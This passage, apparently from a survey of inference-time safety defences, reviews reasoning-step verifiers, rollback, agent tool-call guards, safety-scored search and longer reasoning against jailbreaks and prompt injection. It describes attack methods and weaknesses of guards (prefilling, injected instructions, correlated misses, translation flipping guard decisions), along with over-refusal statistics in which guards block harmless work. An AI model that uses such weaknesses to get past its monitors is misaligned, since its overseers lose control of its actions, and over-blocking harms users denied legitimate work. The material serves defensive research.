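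The prompts for the main tests came from the same four benchmarks. Ghosal and colleagues describe the 500 samples as held out, but the phrase was still selected for these types of attack, so it may work less well on others.

### Why the first few steps were enough

Ghosal and colleagues also tested how long SafeThink has to keep intervening. They allowed it to act only in the first *m* reasoning steps of LlamaV-o1 on JailbreakV-28K, R1-Onevision on HADES and OpenVLThinker on FigStep. In all three cases, attack success fell sharply within three steps, often within two, and later interventions added little.

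They attribute this to the model forming its plan early in the trace and then elaborating on it. The inserted phrase and the safer step that follows remain in the context, so every later step builds on them. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding about the first few tokens of an answer. But the harmful request comes at the start of the attacks in these tests, and a conversation that turns harmful later would need checks that continue throughout.

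The main comparison covers six open models that reason about images, most of them with 7 billion parameters. Ghosal and colleagues sampled three responses to each attack and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4 found harmful content in the reasoning trace or answer of any of them. This is a strict standard, since a model whose responses each had an independent 2% chance of being harmful would have a reported rate of about 6%. The table gives accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems that involve images.

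| Defence | Average attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.01% | 63.51% |
| Empty reasoning trace | 31.09% | 54.41% |
| Minimal reasoning trace | 31.78% | 52.98% |
| Fixed safety sentence at the start | 31.75% | 60.86% |
| SafeThink | 5.30% | 63.46% |

The fixed sentence, "Let's think about safety first", is similar to SafeThink's phrase but far less effective. SafeThink's advantage therefore probably comes from combining the phrase with a verifier that rejects unsafe steps and can insert the phrase again. The largest single improvements were on HADES, where OpenVLThinker's attack success rate fell from 66.7% to 2.2%.

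SafeThink added 0.11 to 0.64 seconds per query on the five models with published timings, which took 6.7 to 8.7 seconds without it. These times come from 100 jailbreak prompts. The delay on ordinary questions could be different, because a refusal can be shorter than a harmful answer, which would offset some of the time spent checking.

The choice of verifier made little difference. LlamaV-o1's attack success rate on JailbreakV-28K fell from 63.3% to 5.7% with Llama-Guard-3 and to 4.8% with Qwen3Guard. The threshold mattered more. Raising it from 0 to 0.3 barely improved safety but lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 61.4% for R1-Onevision and from 64.7% to 60.5% for LlamaV-o1, because the system interrupted harmless reasoning more often.

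The biggest gap in the evidence concerns over-refusal. MathVista questions do not resemble harmful requests, so a verifier is unlikely to reject steps in the answers. Prompts like those in XSTest would be a better test.

### Rolling back and writing again

CARE, the system from Hu and colleagues that deletes flagged text and inserts a self-criticism, applies the same idea to ordinary answers. In the main experiments, it withheld a buffer of 40 tokens, and the guard checked the text every 20 tokens. When the guard flags text, CARE also restores the model's internal state from before the deleted tokens. The deleted text can still influence the next attempt because the prompt asking for the self-criticism includes it. CARE makes at most five attempts.

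On Qwen2.5-7B, deleting the text and sampling again lowered the rate of harmful responses only a little, from 12.28% to 10.06%. The rate fell to 6.09% when Hu and colleagues had the model begin the new text with an apology, and to 5.79% when they instead asked it to criticise its own answer. The full method, which does both, reached 4.53%. An apology and a plain "wait" worked about equally well as openings, presumably because the instruction to reflect already mentioned safety.

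Rollback also made contrastive decoding, an older method, usable. Hu and colleagues found that it ruined the model's answers when applied to every token. Applying it only after an alarm lowered the harmful rate to 4.57% and left the model with a quality score of 49.63, compared with 55.95 for the self-criticism method and 58.34 for simple resampling.

Users have to wait for the buffer to fill before they see any text, and again after each rollback. With the full method, the wait averaged 57 tokens. Hu and colleagues found that lengthening the buffer reduced harmful output more for a given wait than allowing more attempts. With a 20-token buffer, extra attempts stopped helping once the harmful rate had fallen to about 4.5%. With a single attempt and longer buffers, the rate fell to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens. A longer buffer allows the guard to check more text before the user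 sees it, and the system to remove more of what led to the harmful passage.

A version that needs less computation checks only until the first alarm, then keeps the intervention on for the rest of the answer. With contrastive decoding at full strength, it reduced harmful responses to 3.54%, compared with 4.57% for the full system, and shortened the average wait from 58 tokens to 40. But the quality score also fell, from 49.63 to 45.41.

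### Checking the image as well as the answer

*ETA* ("Evaluating Then Aligning"; Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) is one of the earlier methods of this kind for vision-language models. It first checks the image with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, and marks the image as unsafe if it is too similar to a text that lists unsafe categories. After the vision-language model has written a complete answer, a reward model trained to score answers by human preferences checks the answer too.

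ETA intervenes only if both checks indicate danger. Suppose each check wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases and catches 90% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both then reduces false alarms to 1%, but also reduces the share of harmful cases caught to 81%. Ding and colleagues tested several rules and judged this one the best compromise. It left LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on ordinary image questions almost unchanged and added about 0.1 seconds per answer.

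When ETA intervenes, it discards the answer and puts "As an AI assistant," at the start of a new one. It then builds the new answer one sentence at a time, using best-of-N for each. The model writes five candidates for the sentence, and ETA keeps the one with the highest combined score for safety and relevance to the image.

The opening words and the search worked better together than either did alone. On SPA-VL, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 46.0% to 30.9% with only the opening words, to 32.1% with only the search, and to 17.0% with both. With only the opening words, the model often began to refuse, then wrote "However" and continued with harmful content.

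That result is compatible with SafeThink's success in the first few steps because the two methods intervene differently. SafeThink rejects unsafe steps and gives the model a direct safety reminder, whereas ETA's opening words don't mention safety or remove unsafe text that comes later. An early intervention apparently has to change the model's plan and not just the tone of its opening.

ETA also reduced unsafe answers to images optimised to break the model's safety training, from 97.5% to 22.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 100% to 12.5% for the 13-billion-parameter version. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of only about 40 prompts.

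### Checking an agent's actions before they run

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as programs that send email, edit files or transfer money. The model proposes a tool call, the system runs it, and the result becomes part of the context for the next call. Here each tool call is a step, and it must be checked before it runs, because deleting text from the context afterwards would not reverse a transfer or unsend an email.

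Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which chatbots without tools mostly avoid. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or a message, and the agent may follow them even though the user's request is harmless.

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a 7-billion-parameter guard, TS-Guard, to check tool calls for both problems. It reads the user's request, the agent's history and the proposed call, then writes a short analysis and judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an injected instruction, and whether the call is safe, unsafe or in between. In training, each wrong judgment reduced the reward by a third of its maximum.

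They tested it on individual steps from three benchmarks. AgentHarm contains harmful user requests, while Agent Security Bench (ASB) and AgentDojo contain prompt injections. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the share of unsafe calls caught. Calls that fall between safe and unsafe count as unsafe.

| Guard | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 84.8% (97.0%) | 95.0% (93.9%) | 91.7% (89.5%) |
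| GPT-4o | 75.2% (96.2%) | 65.8% (60.1%) | 55.7% (100%) |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 81.5% (81.3%) | 54.7% (15.5%) | 74.8% (21.9%) |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 80.6% (85.0%) | 53.5% (7.6%) | 70.6% (1.7%) |

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are content filters trained to recognise harmful prompts and responses. They did well on AgentHarm, where the harm is in the request, but missed most unsafe calls caused by injections. Accuracy alone partly hides these misses because 868 of the 1,220 AgentDojo steps are safe. A guard that approved every call would score 71.1%, slightly more than Qwen3Guard.

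Content filters transfer poorly to tool calls because a call can be dangerous without containing dangerous content. In AgentDojo, the injected tasks use ordinary tools, such as one that sends email. An email that forwards a list of recent transactions looks harmless and may be what the user wanted. It is unsafe only if the instruction came from an attacker, and a guard can tell this only by comparing the call with the user's request and the history.

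GPT-4o, by contrast, caught every unsafe AgentDojo call, but its accuracy implies that it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues observed that many guards flag a call whenever the history contains injected text, even if the agent has ignored it.

### Stopping the agent or telling it what is wrong

Mou and colleagues compared two responses to an alarm. LlamaFirewall, an existing safety system, ends the run. Their own system, TS-Flow, gives the agent TS-Guard's analysis so it can choose a different action. The table shows the results on AgentDojo, with TS-Guard as the checker in both systems.

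| Agent | Response to an alarm | Attack success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | stop | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | no guard | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | stop | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | feedback | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Feedback prevented nearly as many attacks and let the agents complete many more tasks. GPT-4o did better than it had without a guard, probably because it no longer worked on the attacker's task. Its average number of steps fell from 6.4 to 3.8. LlamaFirewall also has a separate input filter, so the two systems differ in more than how they respond.

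The guard's feedback worked better when it included an explanation. On ASB's indirect injections, attacks against Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 86.5% of the time without a guard, 26.0% when the agent received only the safety rating, and 7.0% when it received the full analysis. The extra text lengthened the agents' input by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen2.5-14B.

Rollback is another option when the system can restore the agent's environment. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) saves the state of the environment at intervals and returns to a saved state after detecting an attack. It then restricts which tools the agent may use until a period without problems has passed. Rollback can undo changes to files or a database, but not effects outside the environment.

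### Training a guard not to block too much

A guard can be accurate on average and still make one kind of error far too often. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AgentDoG, an earlier agent guard with 4 billion parameters, recognised 98.8% of unsafe examples but only 26.5% of safe ones. Qwen3-4B, a general model of the same size, had the reverse problem, recognising 22.2% of unsafe examples and 98.9% of safe ones.

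The training data for StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter guard model, is designed to stop it from relying on a tool's name or the mere presence of an injection. Each unsafe action comes with alternatives that follow exactly the same history. In one the agent refuses, and in another it notices the risk and finds a safe way to continue. A further example uses the same tools for a harmless purpose. A later stage of training gives more weight to whichever group, safe or unsafe, the guard is currently judging less accurately.

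StepGuard averaged 84.8% accuracy on individual steps, slightly above TS-Guard's 84.0% in the same comparison. It scored 95.7% on AgentDojo steps but only 73.8% on AgentHarm steps, where the content filters Qwen3Guard (80.0%) and Llama Guard (82.2%) did better. Adding 1,000 examples of openly harmful requests to StepGuard's training data raised its AgentHarm accuracy by 8.3 points, so the weakness came at least partly from the choice of data.

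Zheng and colleagues then used the guards to protect a working agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AgentDyn is a newer prompt-injection benchmark with changing environments. For AgentHarm, the table shows a score for harmful actions instead of attack success.

| Measure | No guard | TS-Guard | ShieldAgent | StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack success | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18.1% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 89.7% | 92.8% | 85.3% | 90.7% |
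| AgentDyn, attack success | 21.2% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 9.3% |
| AgentDyn, tasks completed | 73.3% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 22.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks completed | 70.9% | 58.4% | 18.7% | 52.8% |

On the two injection benchmarks, StepGuard reduced average attack success by 77.3% and lowered task completion by an average of 2.8 points. The drop in completion was much larger on AgentHarm, where completion of harmless tasks fell by 18 percentage points. Each check took about 0.6 seconds, and checking made up 7.2% of the time spent on an AgentDojo task.

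Tests in other settings also found that guards interfere with harmless work. *AgentGuard* (2026) added a guard to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent handled 62.7% of adversarial steps correctly, up from 25.0%, but the share of harmless work it completed fell from 49% to 42%. Of 300 runs, 100 became safer without losing any harmless work, 29 became safer but lost some, and 25 lost harmless work without becoming safer.

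Low-level actions seem especially easy to misjudge. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) analysed the errors of AGrail, a guard that runs on GPT-4o, and found many false alarms on reading error logs, listing files and authorised deletions, all of which use commands that also appear in attacks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on agents that plan physical actions. Llama Guard raised false alarms on 18.4% of safe tasks when it checked the agent's detailed plan, but on only 2.7% when it checked an earlier stage, probably because action verbs look more dangerous out of context.

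### How false alarms add up

A false alarm rate that looks low for one step can be high for a whole run. If each of *n* safe steps has an independent probability *f* of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

A guard that wrongly flags 1% of safe steps would interrupt about 39% of safe 50-step runs (1 − 0.99^50), assuming its errors are independent.

| False alarms per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
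|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

A guard would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per step to interrupt fewer than 5% of 50-step runs. TS-Guard's accuracy on AgentDojo implies a rate of about 7%, although those steps come from a benchmark of attacks and are harder to judge than most. The published results on task completion are weak evidence about long runs, because the StepGuard agent averaged only 4.2 tool calls per AgentDojo task. At that length, a 1% rate would interrupt about 4% of runs.

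Papers also count false alarms differently. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a safe run as a false alarm if the guard intervenes at any step, while ToolSafe and StepGuard report accuracy on individual steps. Comparing the guards requires converting one measure into the other, and the conversion depends on run length.

How much harm an interruption does depends on what happens next. If the system ends every run it interrupts, 39% of safe runs fail. If it gives the agent feedback instead, the agent may lose only a few seconds explaining or changing its plan. This is probably the strongest reason to prefer feedback for long tasks.

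In practice, false alarms are correlated. A guard may wrongly flag many steps in one type of task and none in others. At the same average false-alarm rate, this interrupts fewer runs than independent errors would, but users with that type of task are interrupted almost every time.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested 19 guards after translating the user requests behind the AgentDojo steps into five languages and leaving the agent's actions unchanged. Translating one request into Turkish raised the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Guards built for agents were the most sensitive to language.

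### Why repeated checks miss the same attacks

A guard that misses one unsafe step in an attack is likely to miss the others, because it processes much the same history at each step. If a guard misses 30% of unsafe steps and an attack needs three of them, it would miss the whole attack only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if its errors were independent. Since they probably aren't, the actual rate is likely to be higher.

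Suppose the guard misses every step of 20% of attacks, perhaps because of how the attacker worded them, and misses 12.5% of the steps in the other attacks. Its average miss rate is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30%. But it entirely misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20%, of three-step attacks. More checks by the same guard cannot bring this share below 20%.

A different guard can help, but only to the extent that it fails on different attacks. If two guards have miss rates m₁ and m₂, the probability that both miss an attack is

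m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where φ is the correlation between their misses. With miss rates of 10% each, both miss 1% of attacks if φ = 0, 3.7% if φ = 0.3 and 7.8% if φ = 0.75. These correlations are realistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of jailbreak defences in which φ ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 across 15 pairs.

Part of the correlation arises because some harmful requests are harder to stop than others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes 71% to 83% of the association between defences to this difference, depending on the statistical method. Attacks on six defences together succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with the 47.3% predicted from attacks on each defence separately. A seven-layer version refused 83% of harmless prompts, whereas 60% were refused by at least one layer when each was tested alone. These tests used single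 prompts to a chat model, so the figures may differ for an agent's steps.

Guards that run on similar language models may be especially likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors agreed more when the models shared a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so switching both guards to more accurate models could make them less independent.

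The order of the checks matters as well. To save time, *PGuard* can send only the content flagged by its fast guard to a slower one that reasons about it. The slower guard can overrule false alarms but can't catch attacks that the fast guard missed. *SAFEHARNESS* has a similar limit because its language model examines only tool calls with intermediate risk scores, while fixed rules approve those with low scores and block those with high ones. Lin and colleagues add checks on incoming text and tool permissions, which use different evidence and might catch some of what the rules let through. To find out, an operator has to run the same attacks against the complete system and count how many get past every check.

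## Searching over candidate answers with a safety score

SafeThink and CARE correct a single answer while the model is writing it. A search method instead has the model write several alternatives and uses a score to choose among them. This takes more computation, because the system discards most of the text. Scoring errors also matter more, since the candidate with the highest score may be the one whose score is most inflated.

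### Three search algorithms

The simplest method is best-of-N, in which the model independently writes N complete answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. With a perfect scorer, the result is harmful only if all N candidates are. If each candidate has a 40% chance of being harmful, this happens 2.6% of the time with four candidates and 0.07% of the time with eight. Best-of-N helps much less when an attack makes nearly every candidate harmful, as the SafeThink tests of plain resampling showed.

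In beam search, a process reward model rates unfinished answers, so the system can drop poor ones early. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, describe a general version with a beam width B₁, the number of partial answers to keep, and a branching factor B₂, the number of continuations to try for each:

1. The model writes B₁ × B₂ opening steps.
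2. The process reward model scores them, and the system keeps the best B₁.
3. The model writes B₂ different continuations of each partial answer that remains.
4. The system repeats the scoring and branching until the answers are complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

The number of verifier calls is

B₁ × B₂ × L / g

where L is the number of steps in an answer and g is the number of steps between checks. With B₁ = B₂ = 4, 20 steps and a check at every step, that makes 320 calls. Best-of-16 generates the same amount of text but needs only 16 calls. Checking every fourth step would reduce the 320 calls to 80. On mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues found that a strong model reached its best accuracy with a check every three steps, while a weaker one needed a check at every step on most problems. The result may not carry over to safety, since harmful content can appear within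 a single step.

Monte Carlo tree search judges a step by how the complete answers that follow from it turn out. The prompt is the root of a tree, and each branch is a possible next step. The algorithm repeats four operations:

1. Selection: starting from the prompt, it follows the most promising steps until it reaches a partial answer that it has not yet extended.
2. Expansion: the model writes several possible next steps.
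3. Rollout: the model continues from one of them to a complete answer, and a scorer rates the result.
4. Backpropagation: the algorithm uses that rating to update the average score of every step on the path.

During selection the algorithm has to balance steps that have done well against steps it has hardly tried. A common rule picks the step with the highest value of

average score + c√(ln n / nᵢ)

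where n is the number of visits to the parent, nᵢ is the number of visits to the step itself, and c sets how much the search favours unfamiliar steps. Suppose one step has an average score of 0.6 after eight visits and another has 0.5 after two. With c = 0.5, their values are 0.87 and 1.04, so the search tries the second step next despite its lower average. A process reward model can shorten the search by scoring partial answers directly, without waiting for a rollout.

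### Why branching did worse than best-of-N

Beam search and tree search help models solve mathematics problems, but Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFFRON-1* that these methods are inefficient at finding safe answers. The experiments used a prefilling attack, which forces the answer to begin with the first few words of a harmful reply, such as "Step 1: Prepare the content:" after a question about distributing pirated films. Llama 3 8B generated the answers, and Llama Guard 3 1B scored the text. The table shows attack success on two sets of harmful requests, with the same compute for each defence.

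| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

The main reason is the compute needed for scoring. Each new branch needs its own verifier call, whereas best-of-N makes one call per finished answer. The verifier has only an eighth as many parameters as the model, but calling it at every branch still used much of the compute budget. Qiu and colleagues add that search methods for mathematics can take a majority vote among the final answers, which is impossible when a request has no single correct answer.

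When Qiu and colleagues raised the number of branches per partial answer from two to four, beam search's attack success rate fell from 78.1% to 56.2%, but its compute rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP (trillions of arithmetic operations). Best-of-N reached about 50% with around 90 TFLOP. The beam search rates equal 25 and 18 out of 32, which suggests the test used about 32 prompts, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The equal-compute comparison is more reliable because it used far more prompts.

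Saffron-1 is still a form of beam search, but its scorer, Qiu and colleagues' multifurcation reward model, predicts a score for every possible next token in one call. An ordinary process reward model scores one text per call, so to compare ten possible next tokens, the system has to append each in turn and call the model ten times. With four partial answers and ten plausible next tokens for each, the multifurcation model reduces the calls per step from 40 to four.

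Saffron-1 uses a scorer trained from Llama Guard 3 1B on 4 million token-level safety scores. Most of its predictions were within one point of the original scorer's, on a scale from −10 to 10. Its scores are unreliable for tokens that never appeared in its training data, so the system excludes them. To keep the text coherent, Saffron-1 also considers only tokens that are fairly likely under the language model. It stores the computation for openings that several branches share.

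Saffron-1 needed about 60 TFLOP to reduce the attack success rate to roughly 40%, while the best alternative needed about 190. The rate fell steadily as Saffron-1 kept more partial answers, from 82.7% with one to 33.6% with 64. Its refusals were also more varied than those of DeepAlign, a fine-tuning defence that opened 77% of its answers with the same sentence.

These results come from outputs of at most 32 tokens after the forced opening. An answer can start to refuse within 32 tokens and then return to the harmful request, as some of LLaVA's answers did after ETA's opening words. Longer outputs might therefore change the attack success rates and perhaps the ranking of the methods. Qiu and colleagues did not test harmless requests, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown. The scorer's list of predictions is specific to one vocabulary, so a model with a different tokenizer needs a new scorer.

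### Filtering tokens by predicted safety

A system can also use token scores without keeping several partial answers. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to estimate

V = probability that the finished answer will be safe, given the prompt and the text so far

At each position, the system works as follows:

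1. The model samples K candidates for the next token.
2. The classifier estimates V for the text with each candidate added.
3. The system accepts the first candidate with V of at least c, a threshold that the operator chooses.
4. If no candidate passes, the system takes the one with the highest V.

In the earlier example, "Sorry", "Sure" and "The" have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Suppose V is 0.99 after "Sorry", 0.3 after "Sure" and 0.8 after "The". With c = 0.5, the filter removes "Sure" and rescales the other two probabilities to 88% and 12%, keeping their ratio the same. If every candidate passes, the probabilities don't change.

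Controlled decoding, an older method, instead multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV) and rescales the results. With λ = 2, the probabilities in the example become about 84%, 8% and 8%. The model can still choose "Sure", and the relative probabilities of the two acceptable tokens have changed even though safety didn't require it.

The filter's main attraction is a limit on needless interventions. Suppose the estimates are exact and 100 of 1,000 unfiltered answers would be unsafe. Of the answers for which V ever falls below 0.5, at least half must end up unsafe. Since only 100 answers are unsafe, V can fall below 0.5 in at most 200, and at most 100 of those are safe. The filter therefore disturbs at most 100 of the 900 safe answers, or 11%. In general, for prompts that produce a safe answer with probability *p*, the limit is

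(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − p) / p)

Lowering c to 0.2 reduces the limit to 2.8% but lets through more text that will probably lead to an unsafe answer. The limit is also weakest for risky prompts. If half the answers to a prompt are unsafe, the limit at c = 0.5 is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

Real estimates are not exact, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers, which restores a guarantee for new prompts of the same kind. In their tests, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbed closely followed the target. The table shows the share of answers that a judge rated harmless on three sets of prompts.

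| Prompts | No intervention | Controlled decoding | Value filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

Einbinder and colleagues ran controlled decoding at the weakest of the five strengths they tried elsewhere, so the table probably exaggerates the difference in safety. Across a range of settings, value filtering kept answers closer to the original model's, and its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was similar to or somewhat better than that of other methods. Even when the researchers added random noise to the scores, value filtering still outperformed controlled decoding in all but one comparison.

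Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the classifier's training answers and judged the final results. If it consistently labels some kind of harmful answer as safe, the classifier will learn the same error and the evaluation will not detect it. The main results also do not cover deliberate jailbreaks.

### What search adds in training and at test time

Search can also produce training data, and its benefit there is easy to confuse with its benefit at test time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, used it for both. They first fine-tuned a model on 20,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4o had written. The model then ran Monte Carlo tree search on a set of prompts and rated its own final answers for helpfulness H and safety S, each from −1 to 1. The search combined the ratings into one reward:

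R = S·H + 2S

A safe and helpful answer (S = H = 1) scores 3, and a safe refusal with H = −1 scores 1. An unsafe answer with S = −1 scores −1 if it is useless and −3 if it is very helpful. Safe answers therefore always score higher than unsafe ones, and an unsafe answer scores lower the more helpful it is. Adding the two ratings would not guarantee this, because detailed harmful instructions can be rated far more helpful than a refusal.

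The search tree contains many pairs of steps that follow the same partial answer but lead to different average rewards. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to prefer the better step in each pair, then repeated the search and training twice. Finally, they used the trees to train a process reward model for choosing among answers at test time. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on StrongREJECT, averaged over two jailbreak methods, with 1 as the best possible score.

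| Stage | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 |
| After fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning | 0.65 |
| After three rounds of training on search data | 0.88 |
| With beam search at test time | 0.94 |

Training on search data raised the score by 0.23, and searching at test time raised it by another 0.06. Some of the 0.23 may have come from the jailbreak prompts that Zhang and colleagues introduced in the second and third rounds. Although smaller, the 0.06 gain halved the remaining distance from a perfect score. The researchers applied test-time search only to the trained model, so the result does not show how much search would improve an unmodified one.

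Best-of-N and beam search gave about the same improvement at test time. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods' computation by counting the steps the model generated, which leaves out the verifier calls that made beam search inefficient in Qiu and colleagues' tests. Their results therefore give no reason to prefer beam search. In *META-IR*, Miraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended STAIR and reported fewer successful attacks, but they compared their system only with the version of STAIR that had not yet trained on search data. They also did not measure the effect of test-time search separately.

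### Longer reasoning as a defence

A reasoning model can use extra computation without a scorer by producing a longer reasoning trace. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025), from OpenAI, was the first major test of this idea. It varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while under attack. In one task, the model was given an arithmetic problem and told to ignore a passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, the attacker hid instructions in a web page. In most of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

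Both tasks have a clear rule, so it is easy to check whether the model followed it. Harmful requests are often less clear, and the results on them were mixed. Longer reasoning helped against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks but made little difference against an automated attacker that kept rewriting its request. The attacker turned one question about hiding suicide plans from crisis helplines into a request for an "educational comparison" of privacy tools, which a model can answer without breaking an obvious rule. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the attacker's successes to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policies, not to a lack of robustness.

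The researchers also had 40 people try to break o1-preview without knowing how long it was reasoning. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest, so the improvement was not steady. When the researchers tested each level with prompts that had succeeded at the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and about 20% at each of the top three.

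Longer reasoning also helps open models on some safety tasks but not others. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) controlled the length of 12 reasoning models' traces by cutting them off at a limit and adding "Wait," when a model tried to stop early. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to about 75%, and from protecting a secret in the prompt about 60% of the time to about 80%. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every length, and the other models' refusal rates hardly changed either.

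Longer traces were less safe when the attacker could read them, because each extra token is another chance to reveal something harmful. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of traces free of the injected task fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit on trace length increased. On harmful requests, the share of safe traces fell by 20 to 40 percentage points across the models. Exposure in the trace matters less for injected instructions than for secrets or harmful requests, because an attacker who wants to change the final answer gains little from seeing the injected task there.

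Longer reasoning seems to help against altered images only if the model can already cope with them. OpenAI's o1-v misclassified 46% of a set of altered images, and still misclassified 39% at the highest level of reasoning tested. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, suggest that such images prevent a model from following its instructions, so more time to think about the instructions helps little. They told vision-language models to ignore the text in a picture, then optimised the pixels to make the models repeat it. The instruction did not protect ordinary LLaVA-1.5, but it made the attack much harder against a version trained on altered images. InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model, also gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers made its image encoder more robust. These tests support the explanation for wrong labels and unwanted text, but not necessarily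 for harmful requests.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) suggest in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that reasoning does little for harmful requests because the model has largely settled whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using only the activation at the first token of the reasoning trace. Across Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on other answers) was 76% to 88%. The word at that position predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the activation.

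A predictable decision could still change during reasoning, so Ri and colleagues also cut traces short and sampled eight final answers from each. They measured disagreement as

4q(1 − q)

where *q* is the share of refusals. This is 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0 when all the answers agree. After only 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2, the level that corresponds to about 95% agreement. The text of a trace often appeared to weigh both sides, but about 74% of these changes of direction came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

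They then compared each model with its reasoning on and off. Between 70% and 97% of prompts led to the same decision, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where decisions changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. With reasoning on, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both kinds, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both.

Other results differ by model family and attack. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that longer reasoning traces weakened the refusal signal in a model's activations, whereas *Safety Paradox* (2026) found that more reasoning strengthened refusals in OpenAI's GPT models. Longer reasoning seems to help models obey an explicit rule, such as ignoring instructions inside a document. The evidence that it helps them decide which requests are harmful is much weaker, especially for open models.

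SafeThink's success in the first few steps is compatible with this, because it changes the trace before the decision is firm. However, the inference-time defences that Ri and colleagues tested either had little effect or reduced attack success by making models refuse more prompts, including harmless ones.

### Safety hacking

Many systems use a safety filter to reject candidates that look unsafe and a reward model to pick the best of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that generating more candidates can make such a system less safe. The paper defines safety hacking as selecting an unsafe answer that passes the learned filter. This can happen without an attacker and without the language model trying to deceive anyone.

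The argument has two stages. In the first, contamination, the filter mistakenly accepts some unsafe answers. In the second, amplification, the reward model may give some of these answers very high scores, and a larger pool is more likely to contain such a high-scoring unsafe answer.

In the simplest case, let ε be the probability that a candidate is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe answer the model could give. One such candidate in the pool is enough to win. The probability that N independent candidates include at least one is

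1 − (1 − ε)^N

With ε = 0.01, this is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% for 100 candidates and 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99% for 500. A very accurate filter only increases the number of candidates needed to reach such probabilities. If ε is one in 10,000, about 30,000 candidates bring the probability to 95%.

Usually some safe answers also get high scores, and then the outcome depends on which group reaches the top more often. Choose any score *t*. Let *a* be the probability that a candidate is safe, passes the filter and scores above *t*, and let *b* be the same probability for an unsafe one. The system certainly returns an unsafe answer if no safe candidate scores above *t* and at least one unsafe candidate does. The probability of this is

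(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

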